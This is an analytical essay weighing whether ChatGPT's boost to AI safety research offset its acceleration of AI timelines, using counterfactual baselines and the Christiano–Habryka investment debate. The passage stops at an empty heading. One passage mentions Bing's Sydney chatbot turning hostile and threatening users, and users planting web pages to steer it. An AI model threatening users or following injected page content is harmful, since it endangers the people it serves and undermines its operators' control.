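# Did ChatGPT's boost to AI safety research offset its acceleration of AI timelines?

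## The release of ChatGPT and the two claims about its effect

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in ordinary language, on the web on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, people with no interest in computing were arguing about what it would do to their jobs and schools. The release also got the public, governments and researchers to pay attention to the danger that advanced AI could one day escape human control. But it drew money and rivals into the field, which may have brought that danger closer. People who fear this danger disagree about whether the added attention made up for the faster progress, and in particular whether the safety research that followed was worth the time lost.

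### What OpenAI released

ChatGPT was built on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text which words tend to follow which. OpenAI (2022) released it free as a "research preview", saying it wanted users' feedback on the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses. The model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI adapted it for conversation using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model towards answers that people rate highly. Human trainers first wrote sample dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several replies to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to build a second model that scores replies, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot until its replies scored higher. The company warned that ChatGPT still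 sometimes wrote plausible nonsense and went along with harmful requests.

Developers had seen most of this before. OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3, the previous generation, since mid-2020 through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), more than 300 applications ran on the model by March 2021, and tens of thousands of developers were building with it. That November, OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in the countries it served. Two days before ChatGPT's release, it gave API customers text-davinci-003, a new model that wrote better and followed more complex instructions, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*. On the day ChatGPT came out, VentureBeat placed it in the same GPT-3.5 series and cited a Scale AI blog post saying that text-davinci-003 was also an RLHF model.

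Developers couldn't buy access to ChatGPT's own model until March 2023. The Decoder reported that early testers switched to it from text-davinci-003 with only minor changes to their prompts, which suggests that the two models were close substitutes.

So the release mainly changed who could try such a model, and how easily. Developers "programmed" GPT-3 by showing it a few examples of the text they wanted, while anyone could type a question into ChatGPT. It is less clear whether this ease of use explains ChatGPT's success. Some observers in early 2023 credited nearly all of it to the free, simple chat window. Others had tried and failed to get good dialogue out of an earlier developer model, and found ChatGPT clearly better on its first day. text-davinci-003 was available for only two days before ChatGPT, which is too short a trial to settle the matter. The cause of the success affects what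 would have happened without the release, because a rival with a comparable model can copy a chat window faster than a training method.

OpenAI seems to have expected little from ChatGPT. Kahn (2023) reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that the company nearly dropped the project. Beta testers were unsure what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI turned to expert chatbots for particular professions, found that it lacked the right data, and returned to the general one without much confidence. Some employees bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess, according to an account that Willison (2023) quoted, was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2023 that he would have expected about a tenth of the hype.

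The best-known figure from those months is 100 million monthly users. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported that analysts at the bank UBS estimated ChatGPT had reached that number in January 2023, two months after launch. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years. The analysts also cited Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic, for an average of about 13 million visitors a day in January, more than double December's level. These are outside estimates, not OpenAI's own count of accounts. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gave 123 million monthly users, based on the same bank's research note. The difference hardly matters here, because either figure is far beyond anything OpenAI had prepared for. The interest also lasted. OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users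 in October 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events*.

### The claim that OpenAI's products reduced the risk

The clearest early statement in the release's favour was Andrew Critch's *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). Critch was deeply worried about AI and had spent about twelve years trying to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or suffers some equally final disaster. He wrote that OpenAI had on balance reduced that risk. His main reason was that OpenAI had released products helpful enough for people to use and fallible enough for people to see them fail, which let society discuss AI concretely rather than in the abstract. For example, anyone who has watched a chatbot confidently state a falsehood has seen that a capable system can go wrong. Critch also credited OpenAI for its public testimony, especially to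 the United States Congress.

Critch had signed the spring 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. He put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at around 20%, or below 10% without a major international effort to regulate AI. These estimates help explain why he gave so much weight to public discussion. If only regulation can prevent disaster, then getting voters and legislators to talk about AI is very valuable, even if it leaves less time.

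His claim covers OpenAI as a whole, and by May 2023 the company's products included GPT-4, a stronger model released that March. He described an effect that worked through public debate, and did not say that the products had increased safety research. A reader could therefore accept his account of public debate and still think that safety research had suffered overall.

In the same post, Critch also put the chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI at 15% to 25%, up from the 10% to 15% he had in mind before he saw how Microsoft was behaving. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and had built a chatbot on its technology. Critch wanted regulators to bar Microsoft from training large models at all, but he thought people were vilifying OpenAI too much. Some who replied objected to judging the companies separately, because Microsoft could only do what it did after OpenAI chose it as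 a partner, and they thought anyone could have foreseen the result. Critch presented "net-positive" as his informed judgement and did not calculate whether the benefits outweighed the added risk.

### The claim that they cost time

His critics replied mainly that OpenAI's releases had shortened timelines by exciting investors and competitors, and that most of the new money went into capabilities. A timeline, in this debate, is the expected time until AI matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, along with the research and spending that increase it. Safety research is work meant to keep advanced AI under control and acting as intended. Here it means technical work unless governance is named.

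The same work can count as both safety and capabilities research, and ChatGPT is an example. OpenAI listed RLHF among the measures that had made its systems less harmful and less untruthful, and the same method made the chatbot pleasant enough to attract a mass public.

A shorter timeline hurts safety research even if the field can hire more people, because part of the work has to happen in order. A researcher proposes a theory of how to control a system, others test it, it fails, and the failure suggests the next theory. More researchers can follow more leads at once, but they cannot start on the third theory until someone has learned what was wrong with the second. Critics who spoke of burning research time were referring to this sequential work. They added that safety researchers needed ChatGPT less than the public did, since researchers could already study similar models through the API.

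Racing means developers moving faster or taking less care because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Kahn reported in January 2023 that Google had declared an internal "code red" over ChatGPT, and that some critics already called the release dangerous. Racing can increase risk without changing timelines, for example if a company cuts testing to ship a system on the planned day.

### How both can be right

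Critch and his critics were largely talking about different dates, and a single release can move both. Critch's argument is about the wake-up, when the public, investors and governments begin to take advanced AI seriously, while his critics' is about when advanced AI arrives.

Suppose, using invented dates, that without ChatGPT the wake-up would have come in November 2023 and advanced AI in November 2032, while with ChatGPT the wake-up came in November 2022 and advanced AI arrives in May 2032. Counting from November 2022, researchers have nine and a half years instead of ten, so the critics are right that the release used up six months. But the time between the wake-up and advanced AI grows from nine years to nine and a half, so Critch's side is right that society has longer to respond after the wake-up. If the speed-up were eighteen months instead of six, both periods would shrink, and the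 release would need some other defence, for instance that people used the remaining time better.

Describing the release as a single wake-up is a simplification, because people noticed ChatGPT at different times. Investors had responded by January 2023. In May, according to Search Engine Journal's timeline, the Pew Research Center found that about six in ten American adults had heard of ChatGPT and 14% had tried it. Altman testified on AI oversight before a Senate subcommittee that same month. Attention to ChatGPT also need not mean concern about losing control of its successors. When Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month that spring, the regulator objected to its handling of personal data and its lack of age checks.

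### What "offset" requires

To determine whether one effect offset the other, we need a baseline, an estimate of each effect, and a common unit for comparing them.

The baseline for measuring the release's effect is the world without the release, which philosophers and economists call the counterfactual. Suppose a phone call wakes you at ten to seven. If you had set your alarm for seven, the call made a difference of ten minutes, but if you had forgotten to set it, the call may have saved your job. The difference the call made depends on what would have happened without it, which you can't learn by studying the call alone.

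Critch's critics granted that OpenAI's products had alarmed the public, but argued that another company's would have done so sooner or later, so OpenAI deserves credit only for the difference in timing. That is correct, but the harms have to be discounted in the same way, because the investment and the racing might also have come anyway, a little later and from another company. One of Critch's defenders argued that the hype was bound to arrive at some point, and that it was better to have it early, with time left to rein the technology in.

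Comparing the two effects requires estimating their size, not just their direction. The claim that ChatGPT shortened timelines could mean by a week or by several years, and the claim that it boosted safety research could mean that it added a dozen researchers or made the field several times larger. People can accept both claims and still disagree about whether the boost offset the acceleration.

Timelines are measured in months and safety research in people or money, while caution has no obvious unit. One workable common unit is the person-year, one person's full-time work for a year. To use invented numbers again, a field of 100 researchers that loses six months loses 50 person-years. If the release brings in 20 people who would not otherwise have come, and each works for five years, the field gains 100, for an apparent net gain of 50. But this calculation treats a newcomer's first year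 as equal to a veteran's tenth, ignores the work that has to happen in sequence, and leaves out the public debate that Critch cared about most. The alternative is to express every effect as a change in the probability of catastrophe, which can account for regulation and carelessness as well as research. However, nobody can measure that probability, and careful people's estimates of it differ widely.

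The assessment has five steps. The first is to choose a baseline and estimate how much later the wake-up would have come in it. The second is to estimate how much sooner advanced AI arrives because of the release, and how much of that lead lasts, since a slower stretch may follow an early burst of progress. The third is to estimate how racing affected developers' caution. The fourth is to count the safety research that the release added beyond what the baseline would have had. The last is to compare the gains and losses in a single unit, and to vary the assumptions to see which ones change whether the net effect is positive or negative.

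## Choosing what would have happened without the release

If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022, the public would almost certainly have encountered a capable chatbot later. Guesses at the length of this wake-up delay (w) range from about three months to seven years. Much of that range exists because some people remove only the product launch from their imagined past, while others remove OpenAI's whole strategy.

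### Three baselines

The smallest change is to cancel only the ChatGPT launch. This baseline is for judging only OpenAI's decision to put a chatbot on the web in autumn 2022. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 had caused the wake-up instead, w would be about 3.4 months. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and left in early 2021, thought ChatGPT took off because people badly underestimated language models, and that GPT-4 would probably have corrected that mistake if nothing else had.

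The delay could have been shorter or longer than 3.4 months. Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. If it would have done so without ChatGPT's example, the wake-up might have come only ten weeks late. But when GPT-4 came out in March, it reached the public largely through ChatGPT, as an upgrade for paying subscribers. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have offered GPT-4 only to developers, as it had done with GPT-3, and the wake-up could have come well after March.

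In another baseline, OpenAI holds back all its chatbots and a competitor goes first. This baseline suits the question of whether it mattered that OpenAI, rather than another company, moved first. One commenter under *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* guessed that Google and others had been about six months from their own releases, which puts w at about six months. A more cautious forecast in the same discussion gave Google a 50% chance of releasing a ChatGPT competitor before 2024 and a 90% chance before 2025. Google had already opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain that March, so the forecaster presumably meant something better than Bard. Bard's release date tells us little about how fast Google would have moved without ChatGPT, because Google was by then responding to ChatGPT under its "code red".

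The longest delay comes from assuming that OpenAI never decided to train ever larger language models on ever more text. Another commenter guessed that the world would then have needed three to seven more years to produce something like ChatGPT. That would put the wake-up between November 2025 and November 2029, so in this baseline it might not have happened yet. The commenter, who called the range eyeballing, reasoned that few organisations could have scaled GPT-2 up into GPT-3 or invested in RLHF, and that fewer still would have tried.

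Some evidence supports a long delay. OpenAI planned GPT-3 around a Microsoft supercomputer with ten thousand of the best chips then available, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a large training run. In early 2023 a Chinese AI researcher argued that no team in China, however good, could have raised a billion dollars for such a vague goal. But Google had invented the transformer, the network design behind all these models, and it published a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, months before GPT-3. A seven-year delay would require Google to have neglected its own invention for most of a decade, so a three-year delay is easier to believe.

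This third baseline, for judging OpenAI as a company, removes GPT-3 as well as ChatGPT, and probably also Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Another company would have led the field in OpenAI's place, and it might have behaved better or worse. The commenter who proposed the range tried to account for this by placing OpenAI at about the 90th percentile of the companies that might have led instead, giving it credit for its charter, its unusual nonprofit structure and its decision to keep GPT-4's technical details private. The commenter did not think this made up for the lost years.

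| Baseline | What changes | Wake-up delay (w) | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 causes the wake-up | OpenAI skips the ChatGPT launch | About 3.4 months | The decision to release |
| A rival releases first | OpenAI holds back its chatbots | About 6 months | OpenAI's moving first |
| Nobody makes the early bet on scale | OpenAI pursues other research | 3 to 7 years | OpenAI's existence and strategy |

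People switch between these baselines without noticing. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch praised OpenAI's public testimony and compared it both with a world where OpenAI had made its testimony or products less accessible and with one where OpenAI did not exist. The first is close to the GPT-4 baseline or the rival baseline, and the second is close to the baseline without the bet on scale. He thought OpenAI compared well with both, and he may be right, but the two can differ by years of delay, and an argument that works for one may fail for the other.

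### Earlier models that woke few people

All three delays are based on the assumption that the wake-up follows soon after a sufficiently capable model appears. GPT-3 is a good test of this. Developers had been using it since 2020 and newspapers had written about it, yet hardly anyone outside the technology industry cared until ChatGPT came out.

Researchers inside the industry did notice GPT-3, but most of them could not approve a budget of billions. At Google, Jeff Dean, then head of its research division, urged his colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT frightened them. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, moved some resources towards language models. Researchers at Meta asked their bosses for the same and got little. Large Chinese companies added language models to their research without dropping anything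 else.

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types, is a second test. It ran on a descendant of GPT-3. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, opened it as a preview in June 2021 and began selling subscriptions a year later. It was a working product that people paid for, so it had proved itself commercially in a way that GPT-3 arguably had not. It caused quarrels among programmers, particularly over copyright, but little alarm among other people, most of whom have no reason to open a code editor.

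GPT-3 and Copilot are reasons to treat the GPT-4 baseline's 3.4 months as nearer the low end of the range, but we can't tell from them how much to add. If OpenAI had sold GPT-4 only to developers, it might have drawn no more public attention than GPT-3 did. But GPT-4 was a much stronger model, and OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, which would have made the news even without a chatbot.

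### What rivals had in 2022

The rival baseline needs a company with a good enough model and the will to release it. Several had the model.

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the press he believed LaMDA was sentient. The story got worldwide coverage, but then people forgot about it, perhaps because almost nobody could try LaMDA themselves. Google let small groups of Americans try a restricted version that August. It also had PaLM, a larger general model announced in April 2022, which was probably the most powerful language model in the world for a time. Google did not turn PaLM into a public chatbot that year. It had a commercial reason for caution, because a chatbot that gives direct answers competes with its ad-funded search engine.

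In September 2022, DeepMind published a paper on Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with human feedback, much as OpenAI would train ChatGPT. DeepMind did not release Sparrow.

According to NDTV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that the company had an early version of Claude 1 before ChatGPT came out. He said Anthropic decided not to release it because it feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. It waited until someone else had released a model, and launched Claude in March 2023. Amodei thought that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result. He called the situation a "one-time overhang". In this debate, an overhang is capability that existing hardware, money or methods would allow but nobody has yet built, whereas Amodei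 used the word for a model that had been built but not released.

This account flatters Amodei's company, came more than three years after the fact, and doesn't show how Claude compared with ChatGPT at the time. But if it is roughly accurate, at least one other laboratory had a chatbot worth releasing, and its leaders expected a release to set companies racing. Amodei added that a couple of other companies could see how powerful these models were. His "few months" is also a rare insider's estimate of the delay gained by holding back a chatbot, and it is much closer to the delay in the first two baselines than to three years. However, Anthropic can hardly be the rival that goes first in the second baseline, since by Amodei's account it was waiting for someone else to go first.

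Two companies released chatbots before OpenAI did. Meta put BlenderBot 3 on the web for American users in August 2022. That November it released Galactica, a model for writing about science, but took the public demonstration down after three days when users showed that it confidently produced nonsense. Character.AI, a start-up whose founders had worked on LaMDA at Google, opened its service to the public in September. It let people chat with invented or famous characters for free, and it attracted devoted users without causing widespread alarm or a commercial rush into AI.

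The commenter who guessed three to seven years also thought that almost any company with OpenAI's technology would have released it out of self-interest. But companies acted differently in 2022. Google held back for commercial reasons and Anthropic for safety reasons, while Meta and Character.AI released products that made less of an impression. A six-month delay is believable if someone at Google would soon have overruled those urging caution, or if Character.AI or Meta would soon have had a much better model, but neither is certain.

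### Why ChatGPT took off

How soon a rival could have matched ChatGPT's success depends on why ChatGPT succeeded. Christiano argued about this in early 2023 with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where much of the wider debate took place.

Christiano attributed most of ChatGPT's effect to three things. OpenAI had trained the model to talk directly to ordinary users as an assistant, and had made it very easy to access. People also hadn't appreciated how good GPT-3 was, or how far language models had come since, so the surprise spread quickly once they could try one. He thought RLHF mattered much less. He expected that the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good conversations.

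Habryka disagreed, arguing that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and was responsible for most of ChatGPT's success. Companies had long struggled to stop chatbots from saying offensive or embarrassing things. Writing enough example conversations to cover every such case would be laborious, but RLHF lets a company mark down bad answers as they appear. Habryka also doubted that someone else would have done the same work soon. He said Anthropic was the only other laboratory that had set up its own RLHF, and he discounted it because so many of its people had come from OpenAI.

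Sparrow shows that he overlooked one. His broader point still partly holds, because Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior researchers, had led work on RLHF at OpenAI.

Christiano's main evidence was a comparison between text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and its predecessor, text-davinci-002, which it had trained with supervised fine-tuning instead. In the head-to-head comparisons he had seen, the newer model was only modestly better. If RLHF were the reason ChatGPT became so popular, one would expect a bigger gap.

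However, such comparisons measure average performance on ordinary tasks. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot to millions of people worries about the worst thing it might say, especially if some users try to make it misbehave. Two models with almost the same benchmark score can differ greatly in how often their output embarrasses the company.

Habryka's evidence was Microsoft's new Bing chatbot. In February 2023, early users discovered that the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, could turn hostile and threaten them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka treated this as close to a natural experiment. Microsoft had spent months using the next best method on an excellent model, and in his view the result was not a viable product.

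Others thought Microsoft had just done the job badly. Sydney often repeated itself, for example, while text-davinci-002 and the LaMDA of early 2022 did not, even though neither had been through RLHF. Bing also read web pages while it answered, and some users planted pages designed to steer it, a kind of attack the older models didn't face. Microsoft's first remedy was to limit each conversation to five exchanges, which required no retraining. Habryka's argument also depends on Branwen having guessed correctly about the training, so Sydney is only suggestive evidence about RLHF.

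The rival chatbots of 2022 are better evidence here than Sydney. BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI both offered free chat in a browser, and neither caused anything like the reaction to ChatGPT. Easy access to a chat window was therefore not enough, and people also needed a model that was useful and reliable enough to trust with a real question. Christiano would accept most of this, since he blamed the failure of earlier chatbots on much weaker underlying models. The two men still disagree about whether OpenAI could have made GPT-3.5 reliable enough without RLHF, and nobody outside OpenAI could test that. Users also noticed that ChatGPT seemed to keep track of much longer conversations than GPT-3 could. This may have contributed to the reaction, and it may have had nothing to do with RLHF.

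Google, Meta, Anthropic, DeepMind and Character.AI had all built conversational systems by the end of 2022, so the idea of chat wasn't scarce, though the format may have been less obvious then than it now seems. *Inside ChatGPT, keeping the lights on while bailing out the hold* (2026) quotes an essay by Lenny Bogdonoff, who worked at OpenAI when ChatGPT launched. He recalled that the format grew out of WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, and that most of the staff did not see its importance at the time compared with alternatives such as an interface that completes code.

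The dispute doesn't affect the GPT-4 baseline, because OpenAI had RLHF and used it on GPT-4 too, but it does affect the rival baseline. If Christiano was right, Google needed little more than its executives' permission, and six months is a fair guess for w. If Habryka was right, the only candidates were Anthropic, which was waiting for others, and DeepMind, which had a paper and no product, so w could easily exceed a year.

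### One baseline for gains and losses

The same baseline has to apply to both the benefits and the harms. The most common mistake is to credit ChatGPT with every gain in AI safety since 2022 while assuming that the AI race would have happened anyway. The opposite mistake is to blame it for the whole race while assuming that the public would have become concerned about AI risk anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows how serious this problem is. Suppose the wake-up brings ten people a month into safety research, and each month by which it comes sooner brings advanced AI forward by 0.2 months, or about six days. In the GPT-4 baseline, where w is 3.4 months, the release leaves the safety field 34 people larger at any later date and brings advanced AI forward by 0.68 months. That is 50 people for each month lost. If no wake-up would ever have come without ChatGPT, then by the end of September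 2026, 46 months after the release, the field has 460 people it would otherwise lack and advanced AI has been brought forward by 9.2 months, which is still 50 people for each month lost.

This agreement disappears if the gain in people is measured against one baseline and the loss of time against the other. Counting all 460 people against a loss of 0.68 months gives about 676 people for each month lost, which makes ChatGPT look very beneficial, while counting 34 people against 9.2 months gives fewer than four and makes it look very harmful. Changing the baseline for both figures together could also alter the rate somewhat, since the effects need not be proportional to the delay, but it would not usually alter it more than a hundredfold.

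Real arguments come close to both mistakes. In the discussion of Critch's post, one commenter passed on a private message about a world without GPT-4. It said that some other product would eventually have scared the public at about the same stage of AI progress, so OpenAI plausibly didn't add the scare but definitely added the race. But a product impressive enough to scare the public would also have shown investors and rivals that there was money to be made. Anyone who blames OpenAI for the whole race has to explain why the later product would have started a milder one. One possible explanation is that Google, if it had moved first from its position of strength, might have panicked less than it did when a much smaller company backed by Microsoft threatened its search business.

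The commenter who estimated the lost time at three to seven years made a related argument. The commenter gave OpenAI no credit for raising the alarm, reasoning that it would have come eventually, but blamed OpenAI for the full three to seven years. This is consistent as long as OpenAI brought the alarm and advanced AI forward by the same number of years. If OpenAI brought the alarm forward by more, it lengthened the time between the two and should get credit for that.

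Defenders of the release tend to make the opposite mistake. One called ChatGPT by far the best thing to happen to the discussion of AI risk since the founding essays of LessWrong. Another reader accepted that awareness had grown, but objected that the release had also brought a great deal of hype and funding, most of it for capabilities. Someone replied by asking whether there was any way to get the public concern without the hype and funding, since the hype seemed to be a large part of why people were worried. If concern and money arrive together, a release that brought one forward by six months brought the other forward by about as much, so neither side can treat only one of them as inevitable.

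Habryka had estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano thought it more sensible to ask how much investment the release had brought forward, and by how long. The same calculation applies to safety funding and new researchers. A researcher who entered the field in 2023 because of ChatGPT, but would otherwise have entered in 2024, counts as one extra year of work. Their whole career would count only if nothing else would ever have drawn them in.

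### Whether slower releases would have alarmed anyone

The commenter who thought Google was six months away also said that those six months might have mattered a great deal. Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 followed ChatGPT within four months, and people could feel how fast AI was improving. If the releases had come more slowly, each a little better than the last, the public might have got used to them and never become alarmed. If so, w is the time until something shocking enough comes along, and the date of the next good chatbot doesn't determine it.

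The events of 2022 fit this worry fairly well. Lemoine's claims about LaMDA, BlenderBot and Character.AI each surprised people a little, and each time the surprise wore off. But the worry applies much less to the GPT-4 baseline, where the public would have gone from knowing almost nothing about language models to encountering GPT-4 in a single step, a bigger jump than the one it actually experienced. Christiano's explanation supports this, because the longer a gap between what people believe and what models can do goes uncorrected, the bigger the surprise. Gradual releases are a danger mainly in the rival baseline, where a cautious Google might have let in a few thousand users at a time.

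A slow series of releases might also have affected investors and the public differently. Investors don't need to be alarmed before they spend money, and some were spending before ChatGPT. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. Jasper, a company that sold marketing copy written by OpenAI's models, raised money at a valuation of $1.5 billion in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. If investment would have kept growing without the release while the public paid little attention, then ChatGPT advanced public concern by more than it advanced the race. That would be a legitimate reason to give it more credit than blame, even with the same baseline for both. But the argument needs evidence that investment would have grown at close to the same pace, and two deals are weak evidence of that.

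*The ChatGPT Moment*, a personal essay from 2026, takes the argument further. Its author imagines the 2020s passing without a breakout AI product. Capabilities advance more slowly, but companies, insurers and security agencies keep adopting AI out of public view, until it is making decisions about people that they cannot examine or contest. The author is confident that safety research would have had no more support, prestige or practical use in that world, because the danger would have seemed too abstract to compete for money and talent. The essay at least counts both the slower progress and the missing support in the same scenario. But it offers little evidence that a decade could have passed without a breakout product, and by the autumn of 2022 Meta and Character.AI had already released chatbots to the public.

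A delay of about three to six months is a reasonable assumption for judging the release itself, given what OpenAI and its rivals had ready in 2022. The delay could have been a year or more if Google had stayed cautious, if RLHF was as important as Habryka thought, or if small steps would not have alarmed anyone. The range of three to seven years is for judging OpenAI's whole history, which includes much more than ChatGPT.

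## Estimating how much sooner advanced AI arrives

In early 2023, Christiano estimated the speed-up from ChatGPT (D) at one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated it at eight to sixteen weeks. Both started from investment because it is the most obvious way a popular chatbot could bring advanced AI closer. The speed-up itself cannot be observed, but some of their inputs can be checked against spending since then.

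### From a popular chatbot to earlier AI

The usual argument that a popular chatbot speeds up AI depends on several steps, any of which can fail. The chatbot draws attention, attention draws investment, and investment pays for chips and researchers, who then produce capable systems sooner.

Attention may not bring much new money, at least at first. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, the companies that run the largest data centres spent $159 billion on buildings, computers and other lasting assets in 2022, and $154 billion in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Platformonomics' *TGIF 79* (2025) notes that this kind of spending, called capital expenditure, fell for the first time at AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

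The companies could still have responded to ChatGPT without raising their budgets, by buying AI chips instead of ordinary servers, and something like this seems to have happened. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found in October 2026 that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, compared with about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Nvidia's H100 chip led the surge, but Nvidia had announced it in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so some of the surge would have happened without ChatGPT.

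More money may also fail to buy more chips or researchers. When companies compete for the same parts, some of the money goes to higher prices. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's record capital spending budget to rising memory-chip prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Researchers take years to train, so in the short run companies mostly hire them from each other.

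And more chips may not produce better models sooner. Chips used to answer users' questions aren't training the next model, and ChatGPT brought an enormous number of questions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the companies building the most capable models. Even when a better model arrives early, slower progress afterwards may erase some of the lead.

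### The $10 billion estimate

Habryka attributed an estimated $10 billion in extra capabilities investment to ChatGPT alone, on top of whatever GPT-3 had caused. He expected most of it to come from Google reallocating its own money and from more investment in the AI industry generally. He thought the figure was modest because ChatGPT had as many users as other $10 billion products and was growing much faster. His dispute with Christiano over RLHF doesn't affect this total.

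Christiano at first found the number totally unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised even OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion, let alone investment in the company. When he asked Habryka how much the world would invest in AI in 2023, Habryka guessed $200–500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and $100–400 billion spent inside companies like Google and Microsoft. $10 billion is 2–5% of that total, and Christiano said he would probably be happy to agree. Much of the disagreement had been about what counts as AI investment.

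Christiano then guessed that raising total investment by 2–5% would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He said the answer would depend on how fast investment was already growing, how much of that growth leads to further growth, how quickly returns diminish and how much skilled people matter. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. This estimate is higher because he thought the release had also sped things up in other ways. He added that he hadn't thought about it much.

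The estimated speed-up is only one to two weeks, despite billions of dollars in extra investment, partly because investment was already growing quickly and a few per cent more money would have arrived soon anyway. If investment grows by 50% a year, an industry that spends 5% more than it otherwise would is spending what it would have spent about six weeks later. Progress also depends on things other than money, such as new ideas, so the speed-up should be shorter than six weeks.

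Habryka's total was probably too high. Another participant calculated that if four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in AI in 2023, paid researchers $300,000 a year on average, and spent two dollars on equipment for each dollar of salary, each would have to hire about 55,000 people. The companies employed roughly 100,000 to 200,000 people each at the time. The participant thought $50 billion for all the major companies together was more realistic. Vanguard's capex figure for 2023, $154 billion, also makes the top of Habryka's range, $400 billion inside established companies, hard to believe. It doesn't settle the question, because capex leaves out salaries and includes much that has nothing to do with AI.

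The estimated speed-up is larger if total AI investment was smaller. If the world had invested only $50 billion in AI in 2023, $10 billion would be 20% of the total. Christiano's conversion is 0.4 to 0.5 weeks per percentage point, so 20% would give a speed-up of eight to ten weeks, which is within Habryka's range.

### Habryka's reasons for a larger effect

Habryka accepted that 2–5% was the right share on his own figures but still expected a speed-up of eight to sixteen weeks, mainly for two reasons. He thought much of the money ChatGPT brought in would go directly towards AGI, unlike most AI investment, and guessed it would therefore count three to five times as much. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to racing.

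The multiplier comes from another of Habryka's guesses, that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI about a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. If an application dollar counts as 1 and an AGI dollar as 10, and a tenth of all AI investment goes to AGI research, the average dollar counts as 1.9. If half of ChatGPT's money goes to AGI research, its average dollar counts as 5.5, or 2.9 times the general average. If nearly all of it does, the ratio is about five. So a multiplier of three to five is consistent with the tenfold guess, as long as AGI research was a small part of AI investment in 2023. Habryka said he had picked the tenfold figure more or less at random and was hugely uncertain about it.

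Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. The chance of a much larger effect could account for the rest. For example, a 5% chance that ChatGPT brought AGI forward by two years adds about five weeks to the average. Habryka's estimate is therefore an average over very different outcomes, and in most of them the speed-up would be shorter than eight weeks.

Combining the multiplier with the smaller total of $50 billion would be a mistake. That total is smaller because it leaves out a lot of loosely related spending, such as investment in chip start-ups, so a larger share of what remains presumably goes toward AGI. If half of all investment goes toward AGI, even a dollar spent entirely on AGI counts for only 1.8 times as much as an average dollar. The multiplier should also have shrunk since 2023 if AGI research has taken up a growing share of AI spending.

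### How much variation there is to explain

Christiano also objected that people credited too many things with large effects. Investment in AI depended on OpenAI's existence, the invention of the transformer, Google's decision not to scale up its models aggressively, Microsoft's willingness to invest, and much else. If each gets as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the effects add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment.

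In reply, Habryka guessed that investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation depends on how well products do. With his total of $200–500 billion, product performance would account for $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that, which he thought was about right for by far the biggest AI product in years, though he wouldn't have been shocked by 40%.

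Then Christiano pointed out a mistake in the argument, and correcting it strengthened Habryka's case. When independent causes combine, their variances (the squares of their typical deviations) add up to the total variance, so their typical effects can add up to more than the typical total deviation. If investment typically deviates from expectations by $100 billion, for example, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². On Habryka's figures, a $10 billion effect needs only about 0.6–4% of the variance that products explain, much less than the 8–20% he thought he had to defend.

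The objection still has some force, because these causes aren't independent. ChatGPT depended on GPT-3, which depended on the transformer, so giving each of them full credit counts some of the same money several times. Christiano's stronger point, which is separate from variance, is that much of the $10 billion might have arrived a few months later anyway, once GPT-4 came out.

### Whether the speed-up can exceed the delay

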